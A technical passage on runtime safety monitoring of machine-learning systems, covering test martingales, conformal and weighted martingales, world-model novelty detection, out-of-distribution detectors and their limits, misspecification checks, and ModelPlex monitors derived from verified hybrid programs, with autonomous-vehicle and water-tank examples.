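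While the model is right, a bettor who keeps backing the same alternative gradually loses her wealth. Suppose the sensor's detection rate is 0.6 for its first 1,000 observations and then falls to 0.4. By then, the bettor who backs 0.4 has typically lost so much that she needs about 1,000 more observations to get back to a wealth of 1, and the 85 observations begin only after that.

The CUSUM procedure avoids this delay by comparing the bettor's current wealth with its lowest past value. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure instead adds a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every step, and raises the alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches a threshold c. Both detect late changes much faster, but they can't keep the probability of a false alarm low forever. Shiryaev-Roberts guarantees that the average time to the first false alarm is at least c steps. With c = 20,000 and ten observations a second,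 that average may be only 33 minutes, so a vehicle would need a far higher threshold.

### Conformal test martingales

These bets need a model that assigns probabilities to observations. Many neural networks output only a single prediction, and others output probabilities that people don't trust. A *conformal test martingale* can monitor such a network by testing only exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the observations doesn't matter. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews the method and notes that all online tests of exchangeability known at the time were conformal test martingales.

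The program first scores how strange each observation is, for example by taking the difference between the network's prediction and the true value. It then calculates a p-value, which is the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one. It breaks ties at random. If the observations are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

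The bettor now bets that the p-values are not uniform. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply her wealth after each p-value by

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1 she bets on small p-values, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies her wealth by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average of h over uniform p-values is 1, which makes the game fair and lets Ville's inequality apply. Their program spreads her wealth over the three values of ε and shifts it between them over time. No single observation can multiply her wealth by more than 1.5, so even after a drastic change she needs at least 12 observations to reach 100.

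The bettor may look only at the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a martingale required to remain fair given all the raw data would have to stay constant, so it could never provide evidence. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) points out that the guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who looks at the raw data to decide when to stop.

A conformal test martingale detects changes in the data, so it can miss a model that has been wrong from the start. If a sensor has always had a detection rate of 0.4, its results are exchangeable and the martingale is not expected to grow, even if the safety estimate assumes 0.6. To catch this error, the engineer has to bet against the model's own probabilities. Computing the scores also often requires the true value of the quantity the network predicted, so the monitor for a distance sensor needs a second instrument to measure the distance.

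### Weighted martingales for harmless changes

Many changes break exchangeability without doing harm. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive, the mix of patients changes but the predictions may remain good. But if a new microbe makes children severely ill, the old relation between age and risk no longer holds. Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone *covariate shift*, and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes *concept shift*.

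WATCH runs two martingales at once. The first monitors only the inputs, and when it detects a change, a classifier estimates how much more common each kind of input has become. The second martingale uses these estimates to weight the earlier scores. If the weights are right and the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged, the weighted p-values are uniform again and the second martingale's wealth should not grow. If the second raises an alarm and the first has detected no change in the inputs, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a concept shift. If both detect a change, they diagnose a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct.

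In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed after 500 observations, but the predictions still met their target reliability of 90%. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one did not. On images with altered brightness, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild or moderate changes but did for severe ones.

They also measured how quickly the method detected harmful concept shifts on three datasets, with the probability of a false alarm set at 0.01. The weighted martingale took 116 to 190 observations on average, while an earlier method that directly tests how often the prediction intervals miss took 537 to 803. Weighting didn't make detection faster, since the ordinary martingale had almost the same delays. With the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, the advantage over a comparable method was much smaller, and on bike-sharing data the two were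 about equally fast.

Early versions of *WATCH* claimed that the weighted p-values were independent under more general conditions than they are. A counterexample with three observations showed that each p-value could be uniform while depending on another. The corrected theorem allows each new observation to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say that their experiments are unaffected because the kind of shift they tested satisfies this condition.

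If a network keeps learning during operation, its own updates may change its scores even when the world has not changed. By adapting to its errors, the network may also make a growing problem look normal. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how useful exchangeability is when the monitored learner produces the scores. An engineer can avoid part of the difficulty by scoring observations with a frozen copy of the network.

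### Detecting changed environments with learned world models

Some reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, plan with a learned world model and so already make a forecast at every step. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) uses the errors in these forecasts to detect lasting changes in the environment. Most of its experiments use DreamerV2, which compresses each camera image x into a code z and summarises past images and actions in a history h.

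Before the agent sees the new image, DreamerV2 predicts z from h. After seeing it, the model computes z from both h and x. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between these two distributions measures how far the image moved the model's beliefs, so it is a form of Bayesian surprise. Instead of choosing a threshold by hand, Zollicoffer and colleagues compare this divergence with two others, for which they replace the history with an empty one, h₀. The agent treats a situation as normal if

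D[p(z|h,x)‖p(z|h)] + D[p(z|h,x)‖p(z|h₀,x)] ≤ D[p(z|h,x)‖p(z|h₀)].

The left side adds the error from ignoring the image to the error from ignoring the history. The right side is the error from ignoring both. In a familiar environment, the history and the image each give a good estimate of the full answer, so the left side is small. After a change, the model predicts the wrong code from the history or can infer little from the image, and the inequality can fail.

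Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, and then altered the environments, for example by making the cars in a road-crossing game invisible. They compared their bound with two other detectors. RIQN uses an ensemble of predictors and a CUSUM procedure, and PP-Mare compares the images that the world model reconstructs before and after it receives the real image. Both need thresholds, which the researchers tuned. The table gives the average error in detection time, in steps, for some of the changes.

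| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars become invisible | at most 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Kangaroo, floors swapped | 9.9 | 85 | 166 |
| Boxing, one arm | 53 | 23 | 348 |
| Cartpole, strong perturbation | 49 | 44 | 5.8 |
| Quadruped, high damping | 113 | 53 | 103 |

The new bound often detected changes fastest, but on the four-legged robot with changed damping, its scores separated normal from altered steps barely better than chance. RIQN was faster in several of the robot simulations, partly because it raised so many alarms. RIQN's false-positive rate averaged about 28% in the robot simulations and 31% in the Atari games, compared with at most 1% for the new bound.

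Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for a vehicle. If it applied to each step, a system that takes ten steps a second could raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. The rate was also measured only in particular simulations, whereas Ville's inequality limits false alarms for any correct model. One could combine the approaches by feeding the world model's errors into a test martingale, though successive errors in a video stream are rarely exchangeable.

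The detection delay also depends on the world model. When Zollicoffer and colleagues applied the bound to a transformer-based model in the road-crossing game, the average delay rose from almost nothing to between 3 and 13 steps, depending on the change. The bound doesn't work with diffusion models that generate images directly, so they used PP-Mare with those models and detected the same changes almost at once.

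Detecting novelty can also help before the agent acts. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) applies it to planning with learned world models, where a planner may otherwise choose actions whose results are predicted wrongly because they are unfamiliar to the model. The paper reports significant benefits but leaves open how they depend on the quality of the world model.

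World-model errors can also come from gaps in the agent's experience rather than changes in the world. In one grid world, Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent that always walked through a door from left to right, so it rarely saw the door from the other side. When they then disabled the goal, the detector mostly flagged the unfamiliar view back through the door, and its accuracy was only 49%. Accuracy rose to 91% when they trained the agent from both sides of the door.

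## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

The tests so far compare a model's forecasts with what happened. A vehicle approaching an obstacle may not have time to wait for the outcome, but it already has the camera frame. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* tries to tell from an input alone whether it comes from a different distribution than the training data. If a frame is unlike anything in training, the network's distance estimate is less trustworthy, and the vehicle can slow down before anyone knows whether the estimate was right.

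A predictive check tests whether a model can reproduce a dataset. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores inputs, often one at a time, without needing a true distance or braking rate for comparison. This makes it fast, but the score describes only the input and doesn't predict what will happen next.

The detector's target is also hard to define exactly. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out that an out-of-distribution input has no universal mathematical definition. They use the term for inputs that are improbable or impossible under the distribution of the training inputs. Other detectors imply other definitions, so two detectors can disagree about a frame even when neither has a bug.

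### AUROC and the false positive rate

A detector computes a familiarity score r(x) for each input x and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. Researchers usually test it on held-out inputs like the training data, mixed with inputs from some other dataset. One common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as a ranking probability:

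AUROC = P( r(x) > r(x′) ) + ½ P( r(x) = r(x′) ),

where x is a random familiar input and x′ a random unfamiliar one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks familiar inputs higher scores 1.

The *false positive rate at 95% true positive rate*, or FPR95, measures missed alarms at a single threshold. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. "Positive" means familiar here, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that raises no alarm. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't give the number of alarms.

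A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.95. The FPR95 is then about 25%, so the detector misses about a quarter of unfamiliar frames. The same threshold also flags 5% of familiar frames, which at ten frames a second means a false alarm about every two seconds. Setting the threshold to flag only one familiar frame in 1,000 makes the detector miss about 78% of unfamiliar frames, and it still raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

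### Classifier confidence

The simplest detectors use the confidence of a classifier that the system already has. For each class k, the classifier computes a number zₖ called a *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest of these probabilities as the familiarity score. With logits of 8, 2 and 1, the score is 0.997. With logits of 2.2, 2 and 1, it is 0.47, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject the second input. Later versions use the largest logit, the entropy of the probabilities, or the "energy score", the logarithm of the sum in the denominator.

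The softmax probabilities sum to one over the listed classes, just as a posterior sums to one over the listed hypotheses. An input that belongs to none of the classes can therefore still get a probability near one for one of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it pictures of dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks with almost the same confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated those dogs from the trucks.

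The opposite error also occurs, because a familiar input can be ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show several objects, so a network can reasonably assign low confidence to any single label. When Li, Lu and colleagues tested how well confidence-based detectors distinguished these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

### Distance between features

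A second family of detectors looks inside the network. Before a classifier computes its logits, it converts the input into a list of numbers called features. The detector records the features of the training inputs, calculates their mean μ_c for each class c and a shared covariance matrix Σ, and measures how far the features e(x) of a new input are from the nearest class:

min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

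This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*. The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales differences in each direction relative to the normal variation in that direction. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an uncorrelated one has a standard deviation of 10, a difference of 5 is large for the first and unremarkable for the second.

Detectors that rely on a classifier's features can miss unfamiliar inputs, because the classifier learns only the features that help with its own task. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. It never needed the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. When they tested it on dogs, the features largely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

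Even when the useful features exist, the detector has to separate them from hundreds of irrelevant ones. In networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. An engineer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like therefore can't choose the directions in advance.

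### Why density misleads

Modelling the inputs themselves seems more direct. A *generative model* learns a probability density p(x) for images, and the detector raises an alarm when a new image has low density. This idea was popular until Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018).

Nalisnick et al. (2019) trained Glow, a generative model that can compute its density exactly, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the density it assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where lower means higher density, the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Glow therefore assigned higher density to the kind of image it had not been trained on. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference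 is about 3,300 bits per image.

A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, and two other types of generative model showed the same effect. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density than house numbers. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the gap in density to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log density.

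A Gaussian distribution shows how high density and ordinary inputs can come apart. Let x have 1,000 independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm of the density is

ln p(x) = −500 ln(2π) − |x|²/2,

where |x| is the distance from the origin. The average of |x|² is 1,000, so samples lie near a radius of √1,000 ≈ 31.6, and nearly all of them are between 29.5 and 33.7. But the density is highest at the origin, where ln p(x) is 500 nats greater than at the typical radius. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm.) The origin is thus about 10²¹⁷ times as dense as a typical sample, although practically no sample ever falls near it.

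This happens because a thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, so doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2⁹⁹⁹. The density falls as the radius grows, but the volume grows faster than the density falls until the radius reaches about 31.6.

Now suppose the unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation. They lie near a radius of 15.8, and their log density under the model is about 375 nats higher than for the familiar inputs. A density detector would rank almost all of them as more familiar than the training data, so its AUROC would be close to zero, even though the model matches the training distribution exactly.

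### Typicality

A *typicality test* accepts an input only if its log density is close to the average log density, neither much lower nor much higher. In the Gaussian example, the deviation from the average is (1,000 − |x|²)/2, which has a standard deviation of about 22 nats. The origin deviates by 500 nats, more than 22 standard deviations, so the test rejects it.

The test can also miss unusual inputs. The point whose 1,000 coordinates all equal 1 has a radius of exactly √1,000, so the test classes it as typical. But the average of its coordinates is 1, while the average for a random sample has a standard deviation of only 0.032. A test based on the average coordinate would reject this point but accept the origin. Li, Lu and colleagues make the same comparison between the two tests and conclude that the choice of what counts as typical is subjective. This choice is similar to choosing a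 diagnostic for a predictive check.

### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better generative models can't solve these problems, because a density depends on how we choose to describe the input. If f is an invertible change of description in one dimension, the density of f(x) is p(x)/|f′(x)|, so the density falls where f spreads points out and rises where f squeezes them together.

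Suppose a vehicle's braking rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 8 m/s². Every rate in that range has the same density, so a density detector gives 2 m/s² the same score as any other rate. At 20 m/s, these rates correspond to stopping distances between 100 and 25 metres. If the engineer records the distance instead, the density at 100 metres is one sixteenth of the density at 25 metres, so the detector scores the weakest braking as the most unusual, even though the vehicle is the same and both densities are correct.

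Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change in how inputs are described can make the density the same everywhere, or rank points by density in almost any order. When the density is uniform, the typicality test also fails, because every point has the average log density. They recommend stating the prior knowledge that makes some inputs count as anomalies. This is good advice for a vehicle, because stopping distance is more directly related to the harm than braking rate is.

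A *likelihood ratio* avoids the dependence on coordinates. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar), and the factor |f′(x)| cancels in this ratio. The ratio can also separate inputs that the density can't. In a one-dimensional example from Li, Lu and colleagues, familiar inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones are normal with mean 2 and variance 1. The inputs −3 and 3 have the same density under the familiar distribution, although −3 is far more probable under that distribution than under the unfamiliar one. Ranking inputs by the correct density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while ranking them by the ratio gives 0.92.

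But the ratio needs a second density, for the inputs that nobody has collected. If the engineer builds that density from images of fog and heavy rain, the ratio measures how much an image resembles fog or rain, and may be of little use for recognising a burst water main.

### Disagreement within a posterior

Instead of modelling the inputs, a detector can compare the predictions of several networks. An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, and a *Bayesian neural network* is a posterior distribution over the weights of one network. In both cases the total uncertainty about a label has two parts:

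entropy of the average prediction = average entropy + disagreement.

If two networks both give "dry" and "wet" a probability of one half, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, so the image is probably just ambiguous. The total is also 1 bit if one network is certain of "dry" and the other of "wet", but all of it comes from disagreement. The hope is that networks that agree on familiar inputs will disagree on strange ones.

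Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue that nothing in Bayesian inference requires uncertainty to be higher for inputs unlike the training data. If there are only two hypotheses, g and h, and they make different predictions for every input, enough data from g will rule out h. No uncertainty then remains about which function is right, even for inputs far from the data, although the model is correct and the inference is exact.

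What happens far from the data depends on the prior. The easiest place to see this is a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions in which a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. Very wide Bayesian neural networks behave like Gaussian processes under suitable priors, and the posterior of a Gaussian process can be calculated exactly. After one observation at x₁ with noise variance s², the posterior variance at a new input x is

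k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²).

With the common kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and s² = 0.01, the variance is about 0.01 at x₁, 0.64 at a distance of 1, and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. A detector needs a variance like this, which is high everywhere except near the data. But with a kernel for functions that repeat at a fixed interval, the variance is also about 0.01 at any whole number of intervals from x₁, even a million.

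The periodic kernel is a reasonable choice if the function really does repeat. When D'Angelo and Henning tried both kernels on periodic data, its squared error on held-out data was about half that of the other (0.014 against 0.029). They argue that, in general, prior knowledge that helps a model extrapolate also makes it confident where it has no data, so disagreement no longer reveals that an input is unfamiliar.

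For networks with the popular ReLU activation function, Henning and colleagues found that uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data, either in the infinitely wide limit or in ordinary networks with carefully sampled posteriors. In one experiment, a network trained to tell two handwritten digits apart was much more uncertain about one genuine test digit than about one picture of clothing. They picked these two images as extremes, so the comparison shows that the uncertainties overlap, but not that the detector fails on average. They also acknowledge that their experiments were limited to low-dimensional problems. Networks with other activation functions behaved more like the first kernel, so the result doesn't apply to every Bayesian network.

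More training data can make Bayesian detection of unfamiliar inputs worse. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed, and detection deteriorated until it was close to that of a single network. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, report that Bayesian scores beat the corresponding non-Bayesian ones on two image datasets. They used at most 5,000 training images, few enough that many different networks would probably still fit the data. Together, the results suggest that disagreement between networks is most useful when data are scarce.

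The average over theories in Scientist AI has the same limit, since it too depends on disagreement that more data can remove.

### When detection is learnable

A detector's designers usually have no examples of the inputs it is supposed to catch. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a program can learn to detect such inputs without examples of them. In their setting, the learner trains only on familiar inputs and is then tested on a mixture in which an unknown share α is unfamiliar. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, for every pair of distributions under consideration.

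If the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions can be anything, detection is learnable only in trivial cases, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose an image is equally probable under both. The best decision is to accept it if 1% of images are unfamiliar and to reject it if 99% are, but the training data contain no information about that percentage.

Clear ice that looks like dry asphalt is an example of such an overlap. If the icy road and the dry road produce the same frames with the same probabilities, no score computed from a frame can tell them apart, however good the network is.

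Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can remain unlearnable even if no input can come from both distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened this result, disproving a conjecture from the earlier paper. It showed that the learner can still fail when it may use any decision rule and the amount of data it needs may vary from case to case. A finite set of familiar inputs always has gaps, and those inputs don't determine whether a gap belongs to the familiar region or the unfamiliar one.

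Detection becomes learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar regions are always more than a known distance τ apart. The learner can then accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region.

How many examples this takes depends on the dimension. If the familiar region is a unit square and τ is 0.1, one example in each of about 200 small cells is enough. In a ten-dimensional cube, the same method would need 10¹⁵ cells. This count is pessimistic for real images, which occupy a much smaller region than all possible pixel values, but someone still has to justify τ.

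Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere, but they show that detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because benchmark datasets have convenient properties of this kind. If so, a good benchmark score is evidence that a detector will recognise unfamiliar inputs like those in the benchmark, but much weaker evidence that it will recognise others.

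### Benchmark results and the wrong question

In a 2025 study, Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, with ImageNet as the familiar data and three other collections as the unfamiliar data. With softmax confidence, an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar at a threshold that rejected 5% of familiar images, a measure called FPR95. The other confidence-based scores had average FPR95s above 60%.

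Larger models did better. On ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are missing from the standard ImageNet set, a ResNet-50 network accepted 77% of the unfamiliar images. The largest model, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%, or 45% with the largest logit as the score. Some improvements may overstate progress, because several of the best models had already trained on the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn.

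Unfamiliar inputs were no easier to recognise in text. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on familiar examples, but it also accepted about 95% of the examples from a dataset of image captions.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. The confidence of a classifier measures how sure it is about a label, and the distance between features measures how unusual its internal representation is. Neither is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution. They tried several remedies:

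- **Outlier exposure.** The network also trains on a set of outlier images, for which it learns to spread its confidence evenly. Detection improved on most of the tests with new classes, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.
- **An extra class for "anything else".** One network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which resemble the familiar classes more.
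- **Combining scores.** Adding confidence and feature distance helped with some models and datasets but not consistently.
- **A modern generative model.** A diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise, failed badly on pictures of textures and did reasonably well on pictures of plants and animals.

The argument about what the scores measure is convincing, but the scores can still be useful, because a score that measures the wrong quantity can correlate with the right one. The largest models did reject about half of the unfamiliar images. The part labelled "irreducible" may also not be entirely irreducible. Li, Lu and colleagues estimated it with a linear classifier that had seen both kinds of features, and a more flexible classifier might separate some inputs that the linear one couldn't. In a safety case, an engineer can use a detector's alarms as evidence of trouble,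 but shouldn't cite a lack of alarms as evidence that the system is safe.

### Unfamiliar data in neural posterior estimation

The inference machine in Scientist AI is a network that outputs an approximate posterior, and users of such networks also need to detect inputs unlike the training data. In *neural posterior estimation*, also called amortized inference, an analyst draws parameters θ from the prior, simulates a dataset x for each, and trains a network on these pairs to output the posterior for θ given x. The trained network then needs only a fraction of a second for each new dataset, which is useful when the exact calculation would take hours.

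The network is trained only on datasets from the simulator. If the simulator is wrong, real data may be unlike all of them, and the network's output may then not be the correct posterior even under the simulator's own model. Simulation-based calibration can't detect this, because it also uses only simulated datasets.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) describes a check that uses the network's own summaries. The first part of the network compresses each dataset x into a short list of numbers z, and the second part computes the posterior from z. The check has three steps:

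1. Simulate new datasets from the model and compute their summaries.
2. Compute the summaries of the real datasets with the same network.
3. Measure the distance between the two groups of summaries.

The distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. For real summaries z and simulated summaries w,

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)],

where z′ and w′ are independent copies and k is a kernel that is large for similar summaries. If both groups have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. Take a single summary with the kernel exp(−(z − w)²/2), and let the simulated values be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the real values have the same variance but a mean of 1, MMD² is about 0.18, and with a mean of 3 it is about 0.90. To set a threshold, the analyst can compute the same distance for many groups of simulated datasets and see how large it gets when the model is right.

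One experiment in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* used data from models with an altered prior, simulator or noise, and the MMD rose in every case. The researchers introduced these faults themselves, so the experiment can't show how often the check would detect faults that nobody thought of.

The check can find only faults that change the summaries, and training tends to keep only the information that helps to estimate θ. Suppose braking rates are normally distributed in the model, and the network summarises each log by its mean and standard deviation. A log with a few dangerously weak stops can have the same mean and standard deviation as a simulated one, in which case it will pass the check. The network isn't extrapolating then, since it gives the same posterior as for a simulated log with that summary, but the forecast of weak braking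 is still wrong. To detect the fault, the analyst would have to add a summary that the posterior doesn't need, such as the lowest rate, or run a predictive check on the log itself.

### Novel inputs and dangerous ones

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would raise many alarms that have no bearing on safety. Snow and stickers can make a stop sign look unlike any in the training data, but if the vehicle still recognises the sign and estimates its distance correctly, and the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the proof that the vehicle stops still applies. Li, Lu and colleagues note that when images are noisy or come from a different hospital, people often want the model to keep working instead of reporting a change. Designers deliberately make networks insensitive to such changes, which also makes the networks' outputs a poor way to detect them.

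A novelty alarm is therefore only a reason to check whether some assumption has failed. Identifying which one is a separate problem in designing the monitor. A vehicle that stopped for every unusual sign would be hard to use, and its operators would soon want to raise the detector's tolerance or switch it off.

A more serious problem is that an image detector can miss faults that don't change the images. A car may be on the road to its driver's house, perhaps the most familiar scene in the training data, with brake pads that have worn down since the last inspection. The camera frames are the same as on the day when the brakes delivered 5 m/s², so the detector would correctly classify them as familiar.

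## Deriving a runtime monitor from a safety proof

The car with worn brake pads produces familiar camera images, but it slows down less than the proof assumes. A monitor can detect this by comparing the car's motion with the motion the model allows. Deriving this check from the verified model avoids leaving out a condition that the proof needs, which an engineer might overlook when writing the check by hand.

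### Why the safety property is the wrong thing to monitor

The simplest monitor, which checks the safety property itself, would detect a violation too late to prevent it. For the vehicle, the property is that v reaches zero no later than d does, so the alarm would go off on impact. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, contrast this with ordinary software. A program that violates a property can often stop and let other code handle the error, but a car can't undo a collision by braking afterwards.

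The next candidate is the *invariant*, the condition that the proof shows stays true once it holds. For the vehicle, this is v² ≤ 2bd. Suppose the worn brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 5, and the car starts braking hard at 20 m/s, 60 metres before the obstacle. The invariant holds at first, because v² is 400 and 2bd is 600. It fails only after 3.3 seconds, when the car is 10 metres from the obstacle, moving at 10 m/s, and needs 16.7 metres to stop. The first reading of the braking rate would have contradicted the model about three seconds earlier, when there may still have been room to steer away.

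*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) adds that an invariant describes only what stays constant when the model runs, so it can leave out conditions that the real system has to meet. The paper instead proposes a *model monitor*, a program that checks each observed change of state and raises an alarm if the verified model doesn't allow it.

### A hybrid program and its proof

ModelPlex, their method for constructing such monitors, starts from a *hybrid program*, which combines a controller's decisions with continuous physical motion. Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow:

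(control ; physics)∗

The two parts are

control: f := ∗ ; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)

physics: t := 0 ; {t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}

Here x is the amount of water, m the maximum and f the net inflow. The program works as follows:

1. The controller picks any flow f.
2. The test after the question mark rules out flows beyond the stated limits. The upper limit is the flow that would just fill the tank in ε seconds.
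3. A clock t starts at zero.
4. The water changes at the rate f. It can't fall below zero, and the controller must choose again within ε seconds.
5. The asterisk after the brackets repeats both parts any number of times.

The program leaves the exact flow open, so one proof covers every controller that stays within the limits. Let α stand for one round of control and physics. In *differential dynamic logic*, [α]S means that S is true after every run of α, while ⟨α⟩S means that S is true after at least one. The engineer proves

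0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [α∗](0 ≤ x ≤ m),

so a tank that starts between empty and full stays there, however long the program runs.

### Reducing the check to arithmetic

At run time, the monitor has two measured states, the previous one (x, f, t) and the present one (x⁺, f⁺, t⁺). It needs to know whether some run of the model leads from the first to the second:

⟨α⟩(x⁺ = x ∧ f⁺ = f ∧ t⁺ = t).

The part in brackets, which Mitsch and Platzer abbreviate as Υ⁺, means that the run ends with the values just measured. This formula would already be a perfect monitor for one step, but to evaluate it, a program would have to search through possible decisions and solve differential equations. ModelPlex does this work in advance with a theorem prover, so the monitor only has to do arithmetic at run time.

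A tiny program from Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper shows how the reduction works. The program a := a + 1 ∪ (b := ∗ ; ?b ≤ 3) either adds 1 to a or sets b to any number up to 3. To find out which changes it allows, the prover takes three steps:

1. It turns the choice ∪ into "or", with one case for each branch.
2. In the first case it replaces a with a + 1, which gives a⁺ = a + 1 ∧ b⁺ = b.
3. In the second case a stays the same, and b⁺ must equal some number that is at most 3. This simplifies to a⁺ = a ∧ b⁺ ≤ 3.

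The monitor accepts a change if either case holds. It raises no alarm if a goes from 2 to 3 while b stays at 3, but it does if a stays at 2 while b goes from 3 to 4.

For the water tank, the arithmetic condition is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

Suppose the tank has a capacity of 100 litres and contains 98, and ε is 2 seconds. The controller may then choose an inflow of up to 1 litre per second. It chooses 0.8, so after 1.5 seconds there should be 99.2 litres. If the sensor shows 99.5, the tank has not overflowed, but the equation for x⁺ fails and the monitor raises an alarm. Perhaps a valve is letting in more water than it should.

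Mitsch and Platzer point out that this condition is easy to get wrong by hand. Someone might turn the assignment t := 0 into the check t⁺ = 0, which is wrong because the clock runs after the assignment. It is also easy to forget that the water level must be non-negative at both the start and the end of the step.

For the vehicle, a similar monitor with ten readings a second would check that a car braking hard from 20 m/s has slowed to 19.5 m/s or less by the next reading. With the worn brakes, the car is still moving at 19.7 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm after the first tenth of a second of braking. It cannot detect the wear while the car is cruising.

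### Controller monitors and model monitors

ModelPlex derives monitors for different points in the control cycle:

| Monitor | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the model allows the controller's decision | Before the decision takes effect |
| Prediction monitor | Whether the decision stays safe if the physics deviates from the model by up to a stated bound | Before the decision takes effect |
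| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the change between two measured states | After the physical effect |

With 98 litres in the tank, the controller monitor would reject an inflow of 1.2 litres per second, and a verified default would replace it. This check doesn't depend on how the controller chose the inflow, so the controller can be an unverified neural network.

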